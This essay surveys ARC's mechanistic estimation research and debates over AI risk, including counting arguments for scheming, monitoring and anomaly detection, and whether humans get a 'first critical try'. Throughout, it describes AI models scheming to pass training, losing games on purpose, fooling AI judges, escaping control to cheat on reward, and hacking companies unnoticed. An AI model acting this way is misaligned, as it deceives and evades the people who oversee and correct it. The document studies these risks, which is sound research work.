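ARC conjectures that, with a suitable explanation, a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well as sampling, and calls this the *matching sampling principle*. Let T be the time it takes to run the network once, and V the variance of its outputs. Averaging 1/ε² random runs takes time T/ε² and gives an expected squared error of ε²V. According to the principle, every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of parameters, with which a mechanistic estimator can match this error in about the same time.

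An explanation that simply contained the answer would satisfy the principle as stated so far. The full version therefore requires the estimator to answer randomly chosen questions about the same network, and to match sampling on average across them.

To see why the conjecture might be true, consider a function with 100 yes/no inputs. A rough analysis suggests that its output is yes half the time, but the true figure is about 49%. It would take around 10,000 random runs to notice the difference. Suppose the reason is that only the first ten inputs affect the output, and that by chance slightly fewer than half of their 1,024 combinations give a yes. If the explanation includes the fact that the other 90 inputs don't matter, the estimator can try all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer.

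An estimator that can check only 512 combinations has to count half of the rest as yes, which is only slightly more accurate than sampling. Because of cases like this, ARC claims only that its estimators can match sampling in general. It expects them to do much better on trained networks, which have far more structure to exploit.

An explanation is only useful if someone can find it, so the "train and explain" version of the principle adds a second program that runs alongside training and builds up the explanation as the network's parameters change. This program must take no more than a fixed multiple of the training time. If it took exactly as long as training, the total computation would double, which ARC considers worthwhile to avoid a catastrophe.

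Developers could then train the network to reduce the estimated probability of catastrophe. Ordinary training can't do this for a sufficiently rare event, because the event may never occur in the samples.

### Results for random and trained networks

ARC began with networks whose parameters are random, as they are before training. For example, we can calculate the average output of a single unit without running it. Suppose the unit computes ReLU(3a + 4b), where a and b are drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The sum 3a + 4b follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Estimating this average by sampling would take about 85,000 runs to get the typical error down to 0.01.

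Later layers are harder because their inputs are no longer independent and no longer follow a bell curve. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues use *cumulant propagation* for this in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). This method describes each layer's activity by its averages, its variances and finer measures of how groups of units vary together, and calculates these from the same measures for the layer before. If the method tracks groups of up to K units, its squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the number of units per layer, n, grows.

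Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers, their best method can match sampling's accuracy with about n times less computation. The proof covers only some kinds of network and only fairly high target accuracies. They also tested the method on networks with 256 units per layer. The table compares these results with ARC's attempts to estimate the behaviour of trained networks.

| Network | Estimate from the parameters, compared with sampling |
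|---|---|
| Random, 2 hidden layers | About 1,000 times more efficient |
| Random, 4 hidden layers | About 10 to 100 times more efficient |
| Random, 8 hidden layers | The most detailed version did worse |
| Trained, 10 parameters | Far more efficient, worked out by hand |
| Trained, 32 parameters | About as efficient, worked out by hand |
| Trained, 432 parameters | No competitive estimate |

The figures for random networks are counts of arithmetic operations, not running times. ARC's method often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has yet optimised it for the hardware.

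The method did especially well on rare events. With enough computation for about 5,700 random runs, sampling is useless for estimating probabilities well below 1 in 5,700, but the mechanistic estimates had a typical error of under 30% even for probabilities a hundred times lower. Wu and colleagues also used the method to train a small network to imitate another. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

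Cumulant propagation starts from the bell curve and tracks only the simplest departures from it. This is enough when a network's parameters are random, but training can make some of the more complicated departures important, and the method would miss them. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares the programme to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, and the inductive step would be a way to update the explanation each time training changes the parameters. ARC expects the inductive step to be much harder.

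In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the final set of parameters. But it had not solved even this case, and nothing it has published since shows an automatic method that works on trained networks. In 2026 it launched a public contest to improve on its methods, with planned prizes totalling at least $100,000, according to its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. The contest also uses random networks. Its host, AIcrowd, notes that ARC's methods break down as networks get deeper, and calls producing such methods for trained networks "remarkably hard".

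Hilton says that methods which use a language model's internal activity have done better than plain sampling at estimating how likely the model is to produce rare outputs. Methods that search for prompts likely to produce those outputs did better still.

### Christiano's two bets

Paul Christiano returned to ARC as its executive director in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he explains that the plan depends mainly on two bets and that he regards it as a backup in case existing alignment methods fail.

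One conjecture, the *no-coincidence principle*, is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation. Christiano credits the name to the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Suppose we expect a search program to solve 1% of a set of random puzzles, and it solves 99%. Christiano says that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the result well enough to predict it approximately from how the computation works.

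Neural networks are an exception so far. We can count how many randomly generated mathematics problems the language model GPT-5.6 solves, but nobody can derive that number from its parameters. Christiano is betting that networks are more complex than other computations but not different in kind, and he thinks this bet is very likely to succeed. The history of mathematics and physics gives it some support. But that history consists mostly of problems simple enough for people to study, so it is weaker evidence about a network with trillions of parameters.

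Christiano's other bet, which he gives a less than even chance, is that finding an explanation for a behaviour is not much harder than finding the behaviour. Mathematicians have discovered thousands of patterns by hand and explained them by hand. Developers now use gradient descent to discover much more complex behaviour, and Christiano hopes that gradient descent can find the explanations too.

The 432-parameter network is a discouraging example because networks of that size are easy to train, yet people who put substantial effort into explaining this one have failed. It isn't a direct test of the bet, though, because they analysed the network by hand and the bet is about an automated search that nobody has built yet. Christiano acknowledges that ARC can't yet give the exhaustive explanation it wants for even the simplest networks. A reader who commented on his post claimed to have derived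 the 432-parameter network's accuracy exactly from its parameters, but the code was private.

Christiano puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals at about 10%. The goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, to extend this to models trained on real-world data, and to use the explanations to answer questions that sampling cannot feasibly answer. ARC would have to achieve these goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Christiano adds that if the approach fails, there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

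He also gives the example of a network that plays chess. A successful estimator would calculate how often the network beats a particular opponent from a given position, with less computation than playing the games would take. If the network had learned to lose on purpose in some situations, its estimated chance of winning would fall in those situations, because the explanation would have to include whatever makes the network play well or badly. The estimator would not identify the losses as deliberate.

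### Inputs that nobody can describe mathematically

Wu and colleagues knew the exact distribution of their inputs, whereas developers of a chatbot know the distribution of its inputs only from examples. We can't deduce from a network's parameters how often people ask for help with homework.

ARC replies that we can learn about the inputs from samples, as long as we don't learn about the model that way. Training has selected the model's parameters to look good to its developers, and possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has selected people's requests to fool anyone. We could therefore use samples to build a mathematical description of the inputs, then calculate how the model behaves on inputs that fit this description. In simple cases, this is more accurate than running the model on the same samples and averaging the results, but ARC has spent very little time on realistic cases.

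This reply doesn't remove the problem of distribution shift. Christiano acknowledges that what the estimator learns about the data also has to hold in new situations. If it learned only from last year's requests, its estimates could go wrong when people start asking for something else, just as OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations could. However, we could change the description to cover inputs that don't exist yet, such as documents from 2032, and recalculate.

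In a published critique of the agenda, a former ARC researcher made the more fundamental objection that some facts have no deeper explanation that a network could use. For example, "Obama" often follows "Barack" because that was a man's name, so the estimator has to treat this as a fact about the data. But it might then treat "the model behaves well when asked" the same way. A model that behaved well only in training would pass, because the estimator would never examine why it behaved well. The critic saw no clear way to decide which facts need an explanation.

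ARC now allows only facts about the inputs to go unexplained, and requires an explanation for everything the network computes from them. It also prefers these facts to be simple. "Obama follows Barack" takes few parameters to represent, while a full statement of when a particular model behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself. This makes it much clearer what needs explaining, but the task is harder because ARC now has to explain all the structure a network has learned. If the bet on the resources needed for explanations fails, this approach fails too.

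The critic also pointed out that a model may rely on things outside itself, such as websites, hired people or another AI system that it builds. An explanation of the model doesn't show whether a system it builds will behave well. ARC accepts this and says its approach is not meant to guarantee that every later system behaves well.

### Hidden structure and missing definitions

Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could, in any practical amount of time, learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. The program could be a neural network. If a network's workings were this hard to recover from its parameters, studying the finished network would reveal no more than testing it.

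ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record each piece of structure as it forms. Suppose a training program tries a huge number of random networks and keeps one that happens to behave unusually badly. The finished parameters may not explain this behaviour, but someone who watched the search would know that the program had selected for it. The plan requires access to the whole training run, so it wouldn't help an auditor who received only the finished model.

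The objection concerns the worst case and doesn't show that ordinary training hides a network's structure in this way. But ARC doesn't know how to turn a record of training into a usable explanation. Its best guess is that the explanation should be some kind of compressed description of the network. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, ARC has no non-trivial example of this step that it fully understands, and continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

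"Mechanistic" also has no formal definition, so nobody can yet state the matching sampling principle as a precise mathematical conjecture. Informally, a mechanistic method must not generalise from seen to unseen behaviour, but researchers still have to judge whether a complicated method does so indirectly. ARC replies that its researchers agree well enough about particular cases to make progress, and that anyone can check whether a method is more accurate than sampling. Hilton suggests that the principle could help to define mechanistic interpretability formally.

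Someone also has to define the event whose probability ARC wants to estimate. *Competing with sampling* describes a simple scheme in which other AI models judge whether each output is catastrophic. A model cleverer than these judges might fool them, and then an accurate estimate of how often they flag outputs would not reflect the danger. Christiano suggests estimating the chance that people would find something badly wrong if they investigated. That chance should rise sharply if a model starts trying to seize power, unless the model could also deceive the investigators.

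### Right answers for the wrong reasons

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* is ARC's idea for catching that kind of deception. If we knew the mechanism that normally makes a model's outputs good, we could check whether it also produced each new output. Suppose a model guards a diamond in a vault, and its developers judge it by the picture from a security camera. Normally the picture looks fine because the diamond is still there. If the model let a thief take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera, the picture would look fine for a different reason. A working anomaly detector would flag this even if no person could see anything wrong with the picture.

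For several years, ARC has hoped to build such a detector, but it has no working method. *A Mike's-Eye View* reports that nobody has stated the idea as a well-defined mathematical conjecture or found serious evidence for it. Its author can't explain how the detector would work and doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either, though many colleagues remain optimistic. ARC has mostly put the idea aside while it tries to explain why models do well in training.

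## From the lack of a guarantee to a claim of danger

Nobody can yet guarantee how a large language model will behave in new situations, but that doesn't make it dangerous. The insect classifier has no guarantee either, and the worst it can do is fail to identify a beetle. A claim of danger needs three further premises: that training is likely to produce a harmful mechanism, not just capable of it; that the harm will appear in a situation developers can't test in advance; and that people won't be able to recover from it.

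If each of these three conditions has a 50% probability, given the ones before it, the probability of disaster is 12.5%. If the probability of a harmful mechanism is only 0.1%, the probability of disaster can't exceed 0.1%, however likely rehearsal and recovery are. Published estimates for one much-discussed mechanism range from 0.1% or less to about 25%, so the probability of disaster depends heavily on which estimate is right.

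### Counting goals

That mechanism is *scheming*, which some researchers call deceptive alignment. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines a schemer as a model that understands its own training and does well in it in order to gain power later. Such a model would also pass tests of its motives, because passing would help it gain that power.

The *counting argument* is a reason to expect schemers. A model that does well in training because it wants to help people has a fairly specific goal. But if doing well in training is also a good way to gain power later, a model that wants to build as many statues as possible has a reason to do well, and so does one that wants to prove theorems forever. Far more goals lead to scheming than to honest good performance, so training seems more likely to produce a schemer.

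Carlsmith prefers a weaker version, the "hazy" counting argument. He argues only that a model could become a schemer in many ways, so we should give the possibility real weight unless we know why training would avoid it. His estimate of about 25% applies to a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than humans, aware of its situation, and trained with today's basic methods on long and varied real-world tasks.

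He also gives reasons why the risk might be lower. Training might keep changing a schemer's goals even when the schemer performs well, in which case scheming wouldn't protect those goals. Scheming also takes extra reasoning, which could hurt performance, and developers could increase that disadvantage by putting models under time pressure.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about ordinary learning. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008 functions fit the training data. The share of these that get even half of the other problems right is too small for standard software to calculate. Such networks nevertheless generalise to new problems,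 and wider networks usually generalise better, although the counting argument implies the opposite in both cases.

Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that the bad solutions exist by rewarding networks for doing badly on data outside the training set. These networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on a test where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, although many of the bad networks lay close to its path through parameter space.

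According to Belrose and Pope, both counting arguments misuse the *principle of indifference*, which gives every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities then depend on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with a paradox from the mathematician Joseph Bertrand, which concerns the chance that a random straight line across a circle, from edge to edge, is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside. The chance is one third if we pick the line's two ends at random, one half if we pick a random point on a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and one quarter if we pick the line's midpoint at random from the whole disc. The share of goals that are harmful could likewise depend on whether we count sentences that describe goals, programs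 that pursue them, or settings of a network's parameters.

Carlsmith answers with an analogy about Bob, who ate at a restaurant on Saturday in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about his tastes, we should give a substantial probability to his having eaten Chinese food. Suppose we then learn that he played golf last week, although the town has far more cinemas than golf courses. This shows that counting options can mislead us about Bob, but not that he dislikes Chinese food.

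Similarly, the success of ordinary learning shows that training favours some kinds of network over others, but critics still have to show that it disfavours schemers. A schemer needn't have failed to generalise, since it could pursue the same goal during and after training but act differently afterwards because the goal then calls for different actions.

### Counting programs

The addition example counts functions, but some defenders of the argument, including the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, say it should count programs instead. In a program 20,000 bits long, memorising 992 answers takes about 14,200 bits and leaves 5,800 free to take any value, so roughly 2⁵⁸⁰⁰ programs of that length contain the memorised answers. If a general method of addition takes 1,000 bits, about 2¹⁹⁰⁰⁰ programs contain it. Counting programs therefore predicts that the network will learn to add, which agrees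 with the evidence that training favours simple rules.

This kind of counting can still favour schemers. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, points out that a program needs bits to specify a helpful goal, while a schemer can have whatever goal its spare bits happen to describe. Suppose the intended goal takes 50 bits to specify. A schemer leaves those bits free but needs extra machinery to notice that it is in training and plan accordingly. If the machinery takes 40 bits, schemers outnumber programs with the intended goal by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1. If it takes 60 bits, the ratio is reversed.

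Nobody has measured either quantity in a real network. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of the simpler goal, partly because both kinds of model need detailed concepts of honesty and human values anyway. Byrnes replies that a very capable system will already have the machinery for planning and deception because other tasks require it. If he is right, scheming adds little to the length of the program, though it still takes time to run.

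Belrose and Pope also reject the idea of a separate slot that could contain any goal. They think a network learns many habits suited to particular situations, and that a "goal" is just our summary of the resulting behaviour. They add that it would be wasteful for a network to keep machinery that can serve any goal when training rewards only one. The CoinRun agent fits this view because its actor and critic didn't share a single goal, but that agent didn't make long plans. Carlsmith's counterexample is a person who buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there. A system that carries out projects over several weeks may need to represent its aims just as explicitly.

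Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. That is much too confident, because refuting an argument for scheming isn't evidence against scheming. They do offer some positive evidence, such as the tendency of networks to learn functions whose outputs change little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. But the model that adopted the murderous robot's goals when told that the year was 1984 did this, although researchers had chosen its training data to produce this sort of effect.

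Even *Counting arguments in AI safety* accepts, in the discussion under the post, that counting provides some evidence, though weaker evidence the further the count is from how developers really train systems. For example, most possible genomes for an animal as clever as a mouse might produce an animal without legs, yet evolution has repeatedly produced legs. We don't know how hard it is to set up a training process that selects for harmlessness as strongly as evolution selected for legs. So counting is a good reason not to dismiss scheming, but it can't support a precise probability.

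### The order in which a model learns

Wheaton, another critic of the case for scheming, puts the probability of scheming below 1% for ordinary training because of the order in which a model is likely to acquire concepts and goals. To deceive its trainers, a model must pursue goals, care about the distant future, understand what the trainers want and know that it is in training. A language model first learns to predict huge amounts of human text, which teaches it what people mean by following instructions and behaving ethically, probably before it has any long-term goal. Later training can then direct the model towards a concept it already has, so it never needs to develop a substitute goal.

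Gradient descent also makes only changes that improve the score immediately. Putting slightly more weight on future outcomes and gaining the ability to recognize that it is in training each improve a model's score only if the other is already in place. On Wheaton's account, there is no reason for either change to come first.

This argument requires training examples in which the intended goal and the substitute call for different actions, so that training can correct the substitute. Wheaton points out that the deception story also assumes such examples, since without them the model would have nothing to hide. That is a good reply about scheming, but the CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal without deceiving anyone, because getting the coin and moving right never called for different actions in its training.

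The order of development may also be less reliable than Wheaton expects. Christiano argues in *Returning to ARC* that a model can drift more easily towards ambitious long-term plans because human text is full of characters who have them. He adds that current systems are already fully aware that developers are evaluating them, so a model that merely wanted people to use it as widely as possible would do whatever made it look well behaved.

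Wheaton explicitly leaves out models that simply seek reward, but Christiano considers these dangerous as well. Penalising bad behaviour may only teach a model to avoid the penalty. A sufficiently capable model might then escape human control so that it could cheat without punishment. A low probability of scheming therefore doesn't imply an equally low probability of harm.

### Do skills or values generalise further?

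The claim that AI systems will naturally keep their skills in new situations but pursue the wrong aims goes back to Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* and a 2022 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky argues that experience of the world corrects false beliefs but not bad values.

Suppose a model has a false belief about the strength of steel. If it uses that belief to design a bridge, the bridge collapses in simulation, and the model can look for its mistake. If the model has also learned to value people's approval more than telling them the truth, it will see flattery that wins approval as a success. It might notice that it values approval, but it would use its existing values to judge whether to change that. Similarly, people who know that nerves spoil their exam results try to stay calm, but people who use contraception don't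 try to realign their desires with what natural selection favoured.

Beren Millidge has argued the opposite, that values should generalise further than skills. Judging whether an outcome is good is usually easier than bringing it about, and human writing discusses values constantly, so a language model learns a great deal about them before it can act competently in the world. Chatbots trained to follow instructions in some languages also follow them in languages missing from that training. However, a model can understand honesty without being honest, as a confidence trickster does.

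Experiments don't settle the question. In new situations, some agents have kept their skills but stopped pursuing the intended goals, some image networks have lost their skills, and good behaviour has sometimes carried over to unrelated fields. Yudkowsky's argument identifies a real difference, but only in what happens after an error, and it doesn't show that the original error in a model's values will be large. People can also correct errors that the world doesn't, provided they can recognise bad behaviour and still have the power to change the model.

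### The first critical attempt

In the same essay, *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky argued that people will eventually lose that power. Developers must therefore succeed on what he calls the "first critical try", the first time they run a system able to kill everyone if its aims are wrong. He didn't claim that the problem is insoluble, and thought that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build a safe superintelligence within months. But scientists normally learn from failed attempts, and nobody would survive this failure to try again.

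Developers also can't safely test a model by giving it a real opportunity to take over. They can stage one, but a capable model may recognise that it is staged and behave differently.

Yudkowsky and Soares developed this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One of their comparisons is with space probes, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach after launch. In 1999, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one program reported the force of the probe's thrusters in imperial units and another expected metric. The engineers had tested many things, but this mistake had its full effect only in flight. NASA could still build other probes after the loss.

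*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that the book relies on analogies, such as one with evolution, and offers no theory that data could refute. This is a reasonable criticism of the book's confident prediction that AI systems will have alien goals and kill everybody. It has less force against the claim about rehearsal, which follows from the definition of an irrecoverable failure but doesn't establish how likely such a failure is.

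The usual reply is that capabilities increase gradually, so developers learn something from each system about the next. In a 2022 response to Yudkowsky, Christiano agreed that the first critical attempt must succeed but said that earlier experiments and failures can help. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a serious failure that people survived and then investigated.

Gradual progress could matter because it gives people a chance to learn from early failures. Suppose AI reaches a dangerous level in ten steps, and the safety methods that worked at one step have a 90% chance of working at the next. If any failure were fatal, the chance of getting through all ten steps would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If people could recover from failures in the first eight steps and repair their methods, only failures in the last two would be fatal, and the chance would rise to 81%. Larger jumps in capability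 would make this less reassuring, because the last recoverable failure would be less like the first fatal one.

Christiano now doubts that watching methods fail will show how to fix them. He points out that more intelligence is enough to get from a model that hacks a company for reward to one that takes over a government, without any conceptually new step. If so, the smaller failures are good warnings of the larger one, but developers may already have learned most of what they can from such failures.

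The transition might also be more abrupt for the people checking the systems than for the systems themselves. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* observes that people can still understand what current models do by reviewing their behaviour directly, sometimes with help from another model. Good behaviour in cases people can check is weaker evidence about cases they can't. AI companies hope that AI systems will help with those cases. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* objects that nobody has tried this before and that failure would kill everyone, so the plan would be worrying even if alignment were easy.

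### Christiano's estimate

In August 2026, Christiano estimated a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He explained in the discussion under *Returning to ARC* that he counts methods as having broken down when developers can't use them to get competitive work out of a system without the system taking over.

This estimate is separate from Christiano's estimate of the chance of a takeover, though he says the two are similar. He thinks it quite likely that methods that could have worked will fail because developers apply them badly. But if existing methods do break down, people may find new ones or agree not to build systems they can't control.

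He worries that many methods could fail at once. Adjusting the training process won't help if all very capable models end up pursuing whatever is rewarded in training, regardless of the details. Monitoring will fail when people can't recognise a malicious action even after another AI system points it out. Better tests might reveal that a model is misaligned, but developers would still need a way to correct it.

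A critic in the same discussion thinks even this is too optimistic. They see no method in use with a real chance of working on much more capable systems, and they describe most current alignment work as ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks loosely associated with good behaviour. As evidence, they claim that recent security incidents occurred at similar rates in all models, even though some companies had invested far more in alignment than others. They also complain that supervision was so poor that developers took weeks to notice their models were hacking other companies.

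Christiano replies that today's systems are far from the limits of existing methods, which developers could apply much more thoroughly. The critic's evidence doesn't refute this, because weeks of unnoticed hacking show that companies supervised their models badly, not that better supervision would have failed. The hacking is, however, good evidence for Christiano's other worry, that developers won't apply the methods well enough. His 20–30% estimate is a considered judgement, not a calculation, so it shouldn't carry the same weight as a measured failure rate.

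### Bridges, medicines and people

The lack of a guarantee does not by itself make a learned model too dangerous. We also rely on bridges, medicines and other people without guarantees. But we trust each of these for particular reasons, and we can check whether the same reasons apply to a neural network.

| | Known mechanism | Record | Limits on damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Engineers can calculate its strength | Centuries of similar bridges | It fails in one place |
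| Medicine | Often understood only in part | Trials, then years of use | Doctors can stop prescribing it |
| Person | Poorly understood, but similar to our own | All of history, plus their own past | One person can do only so much alone |
| Large language model | Very poorly understood | A few years, and often only months for one model | Small in a chat, much larger for an agent with wide access |

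Bridges are most like the steam boiler, because engineers can calculate what a bridge will do under a load it has never carried. But the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in the United States collapsed in 1940, four months after it opened, when the wind twisted its deck in a way its designers hadn't allowed for. Engineers responded by testing later designs in wind tunnels. They could learn from the collapse because it destroyed only one bridge and many people were still alive to study it.

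Medicines show that we can reasonably trust something without knowing how it works. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but researchers didn't discover its main mechanism until 1971. Drug trials are informative partly because human bodies are so alike that a drug's effects on some people are a guide to its effects on others. But trials can miss rare harms. If 3,000 people take a new drug and nobody has a particular side effect, then by the 3/n rule the side effect probably affects fewer than one person in 1,000. Among ten million patients, there could still be up to 10,000 cases. Regulators can accept this risk because the patients also benefit, the cases appear one at a time, and doctors can stop prescribing the drug.

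The comparison with medicines is fair for many uses of AI. A translation program can make mistakes that nobody predicted, but its users can notice them and switch to another program. Staged release works much like the gradual introduction of a drug. The comparison fails for a system whose first serious failure would prevent anyone from withdrawing it.

We trust people partly because we share their biology. We have never seen a new colleague in most of the situations they will face, but we know from ourselves and other people roughly what humans want and fear. A language model learns to write like a person, but this does not show that it works like one, because different mechanisms can produce similar behaviour. We also don't rely on trust alone. Companies have auditors, and countries have courts and elections, because some people behave well only until they gain power. The human record is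 therefore a poor argument for giving anyone, human or not, unlimited power.

Copies of a model are also less independent than people. Suppose one accountant in 1,000 would steal if nobody were checking. A company with 1,000 accountants should expect about one thief. Now suppose 1,000 copies of a single model do the work, and there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the model would steal. Usually no copy steals, but if one does, they all do. The average number of thieves is the same, but the worst case could destroy the company.

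### Can anyone establish alignment at all?

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, makes a stronger claim in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. He says he has proved that nobody can reliably establish that a language model is aligned with human values, either by testing it or by studying its mechanism. People can put a model into a practically unlimited number of situations, so researchers only ever collect evidence from a tiny share of them. For instance, they have never tested a language model that had real power over humanity.

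In Arvan's example, a model might learn to tell people the truth, or to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026 and then to lie. Both rules fit all the evidence before that date. The date has passed, but a later one would work as well. Arvan concludes that no research can reveal which rule a model has learned until it is too late.

This is "saferous" with a date in place of the condition E, and it shows that a record of outputs can't logically exclude every harmful rule. But Arvan also says that if language models were misaligned, we would *probably* find out only after they had hidden it long enough to cause harm. The existence of infinitely many rules that fit the data doesn't show that this is probable.

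The argument is also wrong about mechanisms in general. The explanation of the ten-parameter network and the proofs about small controllers both cover unseen inputs without generalising from a sample of tests. Arvan's two rules don't show that this is impossible for a large language model, though nobody can do it today. Perhaps nobody ever will, either because the calculation is too hard or because nobody can define the property to prove.

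He proposes that we deal with AI systems as we deal with people, using police, the military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad behaviour. These may well be useful, since they limit the damage when trust is misplaced. But his argument applies to them too. A system might respond to deterrence only until it is powerful enough to ignore the police, and no evidence from before then could rule this out. If he relies on deterrence because it has usually worked in the past, he can't reject other evidence about AI systems merely because it comes from the past.
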